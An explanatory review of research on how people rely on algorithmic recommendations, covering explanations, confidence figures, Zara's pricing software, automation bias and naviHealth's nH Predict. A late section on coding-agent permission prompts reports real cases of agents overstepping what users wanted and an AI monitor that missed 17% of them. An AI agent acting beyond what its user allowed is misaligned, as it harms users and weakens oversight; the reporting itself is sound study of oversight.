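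Everyone who had the software's help saw its recommendation and a confidence figure. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short written argument for an LSAT answer. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence figure, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer. On book reviews and LSAT questions, people and software also did better together than either did alone, and explanations again made no significant difference.

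Explanations made people more likely to accept the software's answer whether it was right or wrong, and these two effects largely cancelled out in the averages. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the recommended answer did better when that answer was right and worse when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved performance by 5% when the software was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, which may have taught them to rely on the software less.

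Bansal and colleagues tried to solve the problem by having the software also highlight the words that supported the other answer when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the software less in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, since people who doubt a recommendation may still not know the right answer.

As in the job study, people's opinions were a poor guide to whether the explanations helped. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw explanations selected by a human expert found the software useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the recommendation and confidence figure. The explanations did not make participants significantly more accurate.

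Explanations may help more when they give people new information. Highlighting only draws attention to words the person can already read. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tables of data and one with text, in which non-experts saw either highlighted inputs or similar past examples. Only the examples improved their overall performance. Radensky and colleagues also cite a question-answering experiment in which explanations helped people judge when to trust the software, possibly because the explanations provided new information.

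### Making a recommendation cheaper to check

Explanations often fail to expose mistaken recommendations. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking a recommendation against the risk of accepting it unchecked. If reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, it gives them no new reason to check.

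In an invented example, the software is right 80% of the time and a mistake costs a dollar, so accepting an answer unchecked costs 20 cents on average. The table also expresses the effort of checking in dollars.

| Task | Effort to solve alone | Effort to check the explanation | What a sensible person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 5 cents | 5 cents | Checks, with or without an explanation |
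| Long reading question | 30 cents | 30 cents | Accepts, with or without an explanation |
| Large maze | 50 cents | 5 cents | Accepts without an explanation, checks with one |

For the large maze, she spends 5 cents on checking and has a one in five chance of spending another 50 cents to solve it herself, an average of 15 cents in total. The explanation lowers the cost of the review enough to make it worthwhile under the referral rule.

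The researchers tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people and simulated software. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. The software recommended an exit, and for some participants it also highlighted the path to it. The recommendation was wrong in a fifth of the mazes, and in those the highlighted path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, 340 people solved small, medium or large mazes. Without highlighting, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones, as the account predicts. Highlighting reduced over-reliance on the large mazes and appeared to make people more accurate there. It made no difference on the small mazes, as the researchers expected, or on the medium ones, where they had expected it to help.

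The later experiments directly varied the effort required and the rewards. Highlighted paths reduced over-reliance more than explanations that were harder to follow, such as a written list of directions ("left, up, right, up"). People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they could earn more for a right one. They valued explanations more when the explanations were easy to understand and when the maze was hard.

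This is good evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance, and it is consistent with their failure to do so elsewhere. But mazes are an unusually favourable test, because every bad explanation contained a visible error that proved the recommendation wrong. A doctor who reads that software suspects cancer because of a patient's age and the texture of a shadow may find nothing to contradict. The manager reading the lemonade table can check the promotion and the stock in a minute, but she cannot check whether warm weather adds 20 bottles.

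### Explanations written by language models

Language models can explain almost any answer in clear prose, including a wrong one. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues in which people who read ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answers were wrong. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites evidence that people largely notice when a model's responses are inconsistent but are worse at noticing when they are incorrect. People may therefore fail to notice that an explanation is wrong if it is consistent.

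*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task. The first was visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. Twenty-seven participants answered each puzzle, then could change their answer after seeing the software's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap marking the important parts of the image.

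| | Before any help | After the software's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The software's answer made people more accurate but no more confident. The explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate.

A second experiment on such puzzles split 100 people across five conditions, with puzzles chosen so that the software was right on six out of ten. People who read the language model's explanations corrected only 16% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. People working alone solved only 25% of these puzzles, so even participants who doubted the software could rarely have found the right answer.

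The result was very different with LSAT questions. Eighty people answered ten questions each with help from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six out of ten. The table leaves out a group that saw probabilities.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
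| The answer and the model's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the model's explanations accepted more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and they were the only group to score above the model's own 60%. Part of the reason may be that readers can check a written argument against the text of the question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. However, the puzzles and the LSAT questions also used different language models, and ChatGPT-5 may write better explanations than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The size of the advantage is also uncertain because each group had only 20 people.

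This result may differ from Bansal's because the arguments for wrong answers were produced differently. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from Bansal's experiment, where one of the researchers had condensed a textbook's explanations to two sentences at most and written equally confident arguments for the wrong answers. Those arguments were bound to make mistakes hard to spot. ChatGPT-5 generated arguments for its own wrong answers, and these may have contained gaps that a careful reader could find. Even so, participants left more than half of its wrong answers uncorrected.

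## Showing supporting data, forecasts and confidence

Supporting data are facts, forecasts or records that a person can use to check a recommendation. If software recommends ordering 120 bottles of lemonade, for example, a shop manager can check the order by counting the bottles on the shelf. Unlike an explanation of how the software arrived at 120, supporting data describe the shop and its customers, so they can help her even if she doesn't know how the software works.

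| Supporting data | For the lemonade order | How it can mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying records | Bottles in stock, deliveries due, last week's sales | Someone entered a delivery twice |
| Forecast outcome of each option | Expected sales, waste and profit for 90, 120 and 150 bottles | The forecast has the same faults as the recommendation |
| Reference point | Sales in the same week last year | That week was unusually cold |
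| Link to a source | The supplier's notice of the promotion | The notice gives different dates, and she doesn't open it |
| Confidence figure | "Right for 8 out of 10 similar orders" | The similar orders date from before a rival shop opened |

Records are useful because they can show that the software is wrong. A forecast of each option's outcome rarely does this, because the software recommended 120 bottles based on the same forecast, which gave 120 the highest profit. If the forecast overestimates the number of customers, 120 will still look best on the screen. The forecast does show her how much profit she would lose by ordering 90 if the software is right, and she may spot an impossible figure, such as a customer count larger than the town's population.

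### Zara's clearance sales

Zara, a Spanish fashion chain, sells off its unsold clothes for about two months after each of its two yearly seasons. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes how managers set the clearance prices until 2007. Each week the manager for a country looked at how long the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sale. If it would outlast the clearance period, she cut the price.

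Caro and Gallien worked with Zara's pricing team to develop software that forecasts sales at each possible price and recommends the prices that should bring in the most revenue over the whole sale. Those prices may leave clothes unsold, as in this invented example of 100 shirts priced at €20 each during the season.

| | Priced at €10 | Priced at €15 |
|---|---|---|
| Shirts sold to shoppers | 100 | 70 |
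| Revenue from shoppers | €1,000 | €1,050 |
| Leftovers sold to a wholesaler at €1 each | €0 | €30 |
| Share of stock sold to shoppers | 100% | 70% |
| Revenue as a share of full-price value | 50% | 54% |

A manager who watches the stock will choose €10, and one who watches revenue will choose €15. The last row shows Zara's own measure of a clearance sale, which is total revenue divided by what the stock would have earned at full price.

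Zara tested the software in Belgium and Ireland from January to March 2009, during the clearance sale for the autumn-winter 2008 season. In Belgium, the software recommended prices for twelve groups of more classic women's clothes, while managers used the old method to price eight groups aimed at younger women. Ireland did the reverse, and seven other Western European countries used the old method for everything.

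Caro and Gallien estimated the effect with a difference-in-differences calculation. In Belgium, the classic groups did 0.5 percentage points better on the revenue measure than the younger ones. In the seven other countries they did 2.2 points worse, which suggests that classic clothes were harder to clear that winter. The difference between these gaps, 2.7 points, is the estimated effect of the software. The same calculation gave 2.6 points for Ireland, or 3.1 without one group of clothes for which the managers often ignored the software. Caro and Gallien averaged 2.7 and 3.1 to get 2.9 points. Since Zara usually earned about 50% of the full-price value, this amounts to 5.8% more clearance revenue (2.9 ÷ 50).

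That figure may be slightly too high, since the increase is 5.3% when the omitted group is included. The Irish result is also doubtful, because the same calculation for 2007, before either country had the software, gives an apparent gain of 2.3 points. For Belgium it gives a loss of 1.7 points, so the Belgian evidence is considerably stronger.

The omitted group also shows how a forecast can turn people against a recommendation. One week the managers set their own prices for it, and the software overestimated sales at those prices by 35%. They concluded that the software had been recommending prices that were too high, and in later weeks they used their own prices whenever the two differed. This was reasonable, since software that expects too many buyers will tend to keep prices up. But the size of a forecasting error doesn't show whether the managers' prices would have earned more. Sales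 forecasts were off by about 24% across the pilot, and revenue still seems to have risen. Caro and Gallien report that pricing meetings at first focused mostly on forecasting errors, and that turning the discussion to revenue took deliberate effort.

### Managers who watched the stock

Zara then introduced the software country by country but left the final price to the country managers. A manager could enter a different price and see the new revenue forecast. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied how the managers used this freedom over seven clearance sales. The company had expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily, because the pilot had gone well and their incentive pay rose with revenue. In winter 2010, the managers followed the recommendations much less than the company had hoped.

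| Winter 2010 | Countries with own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 34 | 22 |
| Adopted the recommended price | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

Managers of Zara's own stores had to use the tool but could override it, while franchise managers could ignore it. Managers often cut prices that the software had recommended leaving alone.

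Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca think the managers were still following their old rule. The designers had modelled the screen on the old weekly reports, so it prominently displayed the stock and the date it would run out. The price data fit this account. For each extra week the stock would last, the chance that a manager departed from the recommendation rose by about 0.9 percentage points in own-store countries and 1.0 in franchises. When managers departed from the recommendations, they also tended to group more clothes under a single price than the software advised, which left them fewer prices to set. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*, they handled more than 200 price categories.

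This is good evidence that managers kept using the old rule, but it can't show that the screen was the reason. Managers may also have wanted to clear the shelves for the new collection, as Caro and Gallien acknowledge many retailers do. Zara's software allowed for this only indirectly, by reducing the number of different prices as the sale went on.

The low adherence also shows the limits of forecasting each option's outcome. From the start, a manager could compare the expected revenue at her own price and at the recommended one. The comparison gives her little reason to change her mind if she doubts the forecast or judges her week by how many coats are unsold.

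### Showing revenue, then a reference point

In the summer sale of 2011, Zara began to display the revenue measure for each group of clothes on the screen. A year later it added the manager's own figure for the same group and week of the previous year. A manager who had seen only "54" could now see that her figure had been 50 a year before.

To estimate the effect on franchise managers, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared the change in their adherence with the change among own-store managers:

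effect = (franchises after − franchises before) − (own stores after − own stores before)

Displaying the revenue measure had no significant effect, but adding the reference point raised franchise adherence by about 9.5 percentage points. This estimate is the change at franchises minus the change at own stores, so increases of 12 and 2.5 points, for example, would give an effect of 9.5 points. A reminder that the tool existed seems unlikely to have caused the increase, because displaying the revenue measure would have served as a reminder too.

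The researchers acknowledge a serious weakness in the design. Zara changed every manager's screen at the same time, so the comparison group, own-store managers, also got the changes. These managers had helped to develop the tool and had asked for the changes. If the changes also raised their adherence, the true effect on franchises is larger than 9.5 points. The effect could also be smaller, because the franchises started lower and might have caught up anyway. The researchers did adjust for how long each country had used the tool.

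The gain in adherence was largest, at 15.3 points, among the quarter of franchise managers who had followed the software least. Among the quarter who had followed it most, adherence fell by 4.7 points. Not all of this pattern can be attributed to the reference point, because managers with unusually low or high adherence in one season tend to be closer to the average in the next, even if the screen does not change.

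The evidence on revenue is much weaker than the evidence on adherence. It consists of two charts, one for winter 2010 and one for winter 2013, that plot each country's adherence against its revenue measure. The charts omit the revenue figures, which Zara kept confidential. Both adherence and revenue were higher in 2013, but the charts are three years apart and have no comparison group. IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* adds that managers who departed from the recommendations more often earned less. Weak demand could produce the same pattern, because it could both reduce revenue and lead managers to cut prices more.

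Last year's figure does not help a manager check an individual price either, because she would see the same comparison whether the recommendation was good or bad. It does draw her attention to revenue, which is useful if revenue is the right goal.

### What calibration means

A confidence figure is meant to help with individual cases. To check that it is calibrated, a firm can group past recommendations by stated confidence and compare that confidence with the share that was right in each group, as in this invented record.

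| Stated confidence | Recommendations | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 95% | 200 | 170 | 85% |

The software is calibrated at 60% and 80% but overconfident at 95%. A manager who trusts the 95% figure would expect 10 errors among the 200 recommendations in the last row, but there were 30.

A confidence figure can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone find the wrong recommendations. For example, software that is right 80% of the time could show 80% for every recommendation. The manager also needs to know how often she would be right, since the orders that are hard for the software may be hard for her too.

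### Experiments with confidence figures

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an early experiment in which 72 people saw details of individuals from the 1994 US census, such as age and occupation. Participants predicted whether each individual earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and that of a model trained on the same data. The researchers had confirmed that the model's confidence was well calibrated. Half of the participants also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

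Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when that confidence was above 80%. Those who didn't see it relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. The effect was just as strong for the half of participants who had to decide whether to hand a case to the model without seeing its prediction.

Yet showing the confidence figure did not make final decisions more accurate. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model did better at every level of confidence. Participants mostly agreed with the model already when its confidence was high, and when its confidence was low, they were right to doubt it but their own predictions were even less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence figures would help more if the cases that are difficult for people differed from those that are difficult for the software.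 They tried to create this difference by withholding marital status from one version of the model and telling participants so, but this did not change how much people relied on it. Only 36 people saw the confidence figure, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

Later experiments have mostly been consistent with this. In Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's 2025 fact-checking study, people who saw the AI's calibrated estimate were only about as accurate as the AI alone.

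In a 2026 study, Cohen and colleagues showed some groups the software's probability for every possible answer. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the probabilities were right 60.5% of the time, the highest score of any group, and corrected 37.5% of the software's errors, but the differences between the groups with software help could be due to chance. On the LSAT questions, people who saw the probabilities scored 47.0%, slightly below the 48.5% of those who saw only the software's answer.

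The researchers then calculated that accuracy on the puzzles would have been 69.5% if the software's answer had stood whenever its first choice was clearly more probable than its second, and the participant's answer had stood otherwise. The probabilities therefore contained information that participants failed to use, and a firm might gain more by using them to decide which cases to refer to a person than by displaying them. The researchers worked out this rule afterwards from the same participants' answers, so it still needs testing with new participants.

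Both tasks were an unfavourable test of the probabilities, because the researchers chose the questions so that the software was wrong on exactly four out of ten. If software is right nine times out of ten when it states 90%, selecting extra failures for an experiment makes that 90% too high for the questions participants see. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing cases according to the model's confidence, regardless of whether it was right.

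People's own confidence also affects whether they accept a recommendation. In Cohen's first puzzle experiment, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale cut by about 42% the odds that a participant would switch to a conflicting answer from the software. That is sensible if confident people are usually right. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that participants were more accurate when they felt more confident, with a correlation of 0.48. But a person who is more accurate when confident can still be badly calibrated. She might be right 50% of the time when she feels 80% sure, and 70% of the time when she feels certain.

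### Checking the answer itself

When a system reports a well-calibrated 80% confidence, about four in five such recommendations are correct, but a person still cannot tell whether a particular one is. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that the person needs a way to verify the recommendation, and that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they provide one. Their standard is complementary performance, in which a person and software together do better than either would alone.

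Their argument runs as follows:

1. If a person can't check a recommendation without doing the whole task, she has to trust it blindly or ignore it. Neither makes the pair better than its stronger member.
2. An account of how the software reached its answer usually doesn't settle whether the answer is right. If the account matches her expectations, it may reassure her wrongly. If it doesn't, she may explain the difference away.
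3. If she can check the answer quickly, she can accept the right ones and spend her effort on the rest.

Suppose software is right in 70 cases out of 100, a person alone is right in 80, and she can spot every wrong answer at a glance. She accepts the 70 right answers and works on the other 30 herself. At her usual rate she gets 24 of those right, which brings the total to 94. If the cases the software gets wrong are also harder than average for her and she gets only 12 right, the total is 82, still slightly better than her 80 alone. Software that is less accurate than a person can therefore improve her decisions if its answers are easy to check.

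Fok and Weld compare this with problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Colouring a complicated map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match may take a very long search, but anyone can check the finished map by looking at each border. The highlighted paths in the maze experiments also make an answer easy to check. A link to a source can do the same if the question is a simple matter of fact, the source is trustworthy and the software points to the passage containing the answer. A forecast that a defendant will return to court can't be checked this way, because no passage can establish that it is true.

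As evidence, they list 29 tests of explanations from published studies. In the five where explanations let people check the answer, people and software together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the combination did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but it had done as well when people saw only the recommendation and a confidence score.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations made an answer checkable after the studies had appeared, so knowing the results may have influenced them. Cohen's LSAT experiment is a harder test. Fok and Weld had judged that the short written arguments in Bansal's LSAT experiment did not let people verify the answer, yet in Cohen's experiment people who read ChatGPT-5's arguments did better than the model alone. The experiment did not test whether they also did better than people working alone, but this seems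 likely because those who saw only the model's answer did much worse.

Fok and Weld could reply that a good argument allows partial verification, and they describe checkability as a matter of degree. But then any explanation that helps could count as checkable, which would make the theory impossible to refute. A fair test would first measure how easily people can check each kind of explanation, then whether it improves their decisions. The maze experiments came fairly close to this by varying how much effort checking took.

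A person can also catch a mistake without being able to verify the answer. A manager who sees that the software counted 10 bottles in stock when there are 40 knows that its order is too large, although nobody can yet confirm how many she will sell. Supporting data can help in the same way with bail decisions and medical forecasts, whose outcomes are also still unknown. Fok and Weld's standard is also stricter than some uses require. If a court will not let software decide alone, anything that makes the judge more accurate is worth having, even if the software is still more accurate than she is.

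### Facts about the task

*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) directly compared supporting data with explanations, using results from 180 people. Each person played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether a probe should land. They made a first decision after seeing six charts of the proposed descent, which covered measures such as speed and heating. They made a final decision after seeing the recommendation of a simulated AI, which was right 60% of the time.

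One group of participants began with three screens about the probe's position, the weather and the angle of entry. They judged whether conditions were safe and learned the AI's view, which was always correct. A second group got a one-sentence explanation with the recommendation, naming the charts that supported it. A third group got both, and a fourth got neither.

People who saw neither the explanation nor the facts about conditions made the right final decision about 70% of the time. The other groups each averaged about 80%, with no significant difference between them. Those who saw only the explanation changed their decision to match the AI's slightly more often than those who saw the facts. Srivastava and Feigh count this in favour of showing the facts, because it suggests less over-reliance. But the measure includes switches to both right and wrong recommendations, and the two groups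 ended up about equally accurate, so the extra switching did no obvious harm.

The researchers also conclude that the facts helped people work out when the AI fails. They base this mainly on an earlier experiment, because this study didn't measure it separately. The task also favoured showing the facts, because the researchers had made the AI fail in particular weather and then showed participants the weather. In most workplaces, nobody knows so precisely which facts will reveal the software's mistakes.

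The comparison has two further problems. The results for people with no help and for people with only the facts came from earlier experiments, so the groups may have differed from the start. Participants who saw the facts also had to judge the conditions themselves before the AI recommended anything, which may have helped them as much as the facts did.

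## Getting people to judge instead of clicking approve

An approve button, unlike the task in the spacecraft experiment, lets people accept a recommendation without judging anything for themselves. This may lead to automation bias, which can cause errors in both directions. A doctor may prescribe a dangerous drug because the software gave no warning, or withhold a suitable one because it gave a false warning. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which false warnings increased prescribing errors by 56.9%.

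### How review becomes a formality

Suppose that a shop manager reviews 50 orders a week and spends five minutes on each.

1. Most recommendations are right. At first the software is right 80% of the time, so ten of the 50 orders are wrong. If she spots them all, she finds one for every 25 minutes of checking.
2. Errors grow rare. The supplier improves the software until it is right 98% of the time, which leaves one wrong order a week.
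3. Checking still costs as much as before. She now spends more than four hours to find one error.
4. Agreement needs no defence. If she changes an order and the shelf runs empty, her boss will ask why. If she approves a bad order, she can answer that the software recommended it.
5. Skill fades. After a year of approving orders she has seldom worked one out herself, so she is less likely to recognise a bad one.

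It is sensible to check less as errors become rarer. Under the referral rule, an order this likely to be right may not be worth reviewing. The danger is that the firm still treats her approval as a safeguard, and perhaps lets the software place larger orders because of it.

Field data rarely show how far people have slipped from judging recommendations into simply approving them. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, software that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. Only 18% of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend. These figures don't establish that officials were rubber-stamping, because the 3.2% covers all ratings, not just the high ones. If the software correctly rates most prisoners as low-risk, officials could agree with nearly all its ratings and still challenge many of the high ones. They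 probably also didn't know the 18% figure, which the system does not display.

Experiments also seldom address how people's behaviour changes as they keep using algorithmic assistance. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of such assistance and found that only 51 did.

### Changing the wrong recommendations

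People who pay attention can still be poor monitors. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, gave 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, the test-score task from Dietvorst's experiments. Participants chose to receive forecasts from either a statistical model or another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. For 108 participants, the forecast became their answer. The other 184 found it already filled in and could submit or change it.

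Participants who could change the forecasts did so 63% of the time, so they weren't just clicking approve. Their changes made the forecasts slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 for participants who could not make changes. They also intervened less where the forecast was furthest from the truth.

| Error in the recommended forecast | Share that participants changed | Average size of a change |
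|---|---|---|
| Less than 26 percentiles | 64% | 11.3 percentiles |
| 26 percentiles or more | 60% | 9.6 percentiles |

This is probably because participants could not tell which forecasts had large errors. They had the same nine facts about each student that the model used. If a student did far better than those facts suggested, the forecast would be badly wrong but still look reasonable to participants. They also received no feedback to learn from.

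A doctor who can examine the patient is in a better position, and the four-point difference between the two shares is small. But a firm that adds a reviewer to stop bad decisions needs to know what information the reviewer will have that the software lacks. The firm would not have learned this from participants' opinions. On average, they answered 75 when asked how often a person should monitor important algorithmic decisions, on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

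### Two scores for the same applicant

Experienced staff at a working institution may be harder to sway. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,545 applications to a highly selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, which reflected how likely the university was to admit such an applicant, based on its past decisions.

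The researchers had trained two models on slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate overall, yet they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see. They could therefore test the effect of a better score without giving anyone a score from a model that they knew to be worse. For the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, they calculated:

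sensitivity = admission rate when officers saw the higher score − admission rate when they saw the lower score

The result was 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the two scores widened, as it would have if officers had followed the score mechanically.

The finding is less reassuring given how few applicants got in. The university admitted about 4.0% of these applicants when officers saw the lower score, so 0.42 percentage points is an increase of about a tenth. Lee and colleagues can rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point, but an effect of that size would still raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter.

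The result also doesn't prove that officers were exercising oversight, as Lee and colleagues warn. Officers may have ignored the score or used it while allowing for its imprecision, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

The score also came without a recommendation to admit or reject. The university intended it to help officers decide which applications to read early and notice strong ones they might be overlooking, and no one was admitted or eliminated by score alone. Officers had no proposed decision to approve, so they had to read the essays and references and reach their own. The lack of a recommendation may explain the result as well as the officers' expertise does, but the experiment did not vary either factor.

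### Staff with a target for agreement

The university left its officers free to disregard the score, but an employer can penalize staff for disagreeing with an algorithm. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group, manages post-hospital care for older Americans with private Medicare plans. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing her with six million others in a database.

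Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, described the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The software estimated a stay of 16.6 days. On the 17th day her insurer, a client of naviHealth, stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that it owed her thousands of dollars.

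According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth's target for 2023 was to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days its software projected. The 2022 target was 3%, according to Ars Technica's summary of their reporting. For a patient with a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, an extra week for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for the others.

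Former case managers told the reporters that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company had fired her for failing to meet performance goals. According to Ars Technica, these included keeping up with her paperwork as well as meeting the length-of-stay target.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. The company told Healthcare Dive that it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan, and that a lawsuit over the software has no merit. A naviHealth spokesman told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only".

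UnitedHealth Group describes its procedure in *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). Care coordinators, typically nurses or therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that the care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

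Even if a physician makes every denial, a target for the coordinators could affect the outcome, because the coordinators assemble the records and decide whether to press for more care. The physician's review would correct this only if it was thorough. When staff complained in 2021 that one reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for continued care, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told Ross and Herman that the company did not know of this complaint and trains its reviewers to read every document.

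No court has decided which account is right. The patients' surviving claims, for breach of contract and of good faith, rest on plan documents that said clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the companies to produce records of how they had evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors since November 2017, as well as documents on whether they had designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions. The magistrate judge left the question of how they used it for later. The parties were still arguing over a motion to amend in August, when the patients' lawyers filed *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

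The order also cites a Senate report's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. UnitedHealth changed the firm managing this care and the software at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase how much the software contributed. The pay and discipline records should be better evidence, since they could be used to check whether staff were penalized for disagreeing with the estimate.

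### Approval prompts in AI agents

AI coding agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Many ask permission first, so a programmer may have to click approve many times an hour. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. Its engineers described a problem they called approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

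The figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Most commands are harmless, and someone who read every prompt might approve just as many. But the few dangerous commands appear in the same small box as the rest, and the user has good reason to expect another harmless one.

Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. In October 2025 it introduced a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections and lets it work there without asking. The company said this cut prompts by 84% in its own use. In March 2026 it added a mode in which another AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that seem to go beyond what the user wanted. In Anthropic's tests, this check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

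Letting about nine of 52 such actions through is worse than a careful person would do, but perhaps no worse than a tired one would. We can't tell from the approval rate, because it doesn't measure how many of the 52 a typical user would have stopped.

Some experienced users had already stopped approving each step of a coding agent's work. In Anthropic's usage data from February 2026, new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to monitor the agent instead of approving each step, which is reasonable when they can test the code and restore an earlier version.

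It is less reasonable for an office agent that sends e-mails or makes payments. A prompt just before a payment is easier to justify because it appears rarely and a payment is hard to reverse. Office workers may also be less able than programmers to judge what an agent is about to do. All these figures come from a company that sells the agent and benefits if people can use it with fewer interruptions.

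### Deciding before seeing the advice

With fewer prompts, people can give each one more attention, but they still see the machine's answer before forming their own. Agudo and colleagues tested the opposite order with 150 people in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. Ratings from a supposed AI system agreed with the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the other group judged it after.

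| Share of participants who judged correctly | Before seeing the AI's rating | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| The case in which the AI was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Both cases in which the AI was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

Advice clearly changed people's judgements, for better and for worse, but whether they saw it before or after judging for themselves had much less effect on the final result. The first group judged the third case alone, then saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change their answer. After seeing it, 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the rating first, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people who had reached the right answer unaided abandoned it within about a minute.

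However, only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the AI's wrong rating, while 67 settled on "medium". The wrong advice seems to have made people doubt clear evidence more often than it made them reverse their verdict. A court that counted only how often judges adopted the software's rating would miss this effect.

In a second experiment, 260 people rated the probability of guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's rating and 28 among those who had. Other studies are more favourable to deciding first. Agudo and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which people who predicted defendants' behaviour both before and after seeing a risk score were more accurate than those who saw the score first or not at all.

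Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several forms of what they called cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI offered suggestions, some of them wrong. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion with an explanation. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to see it.

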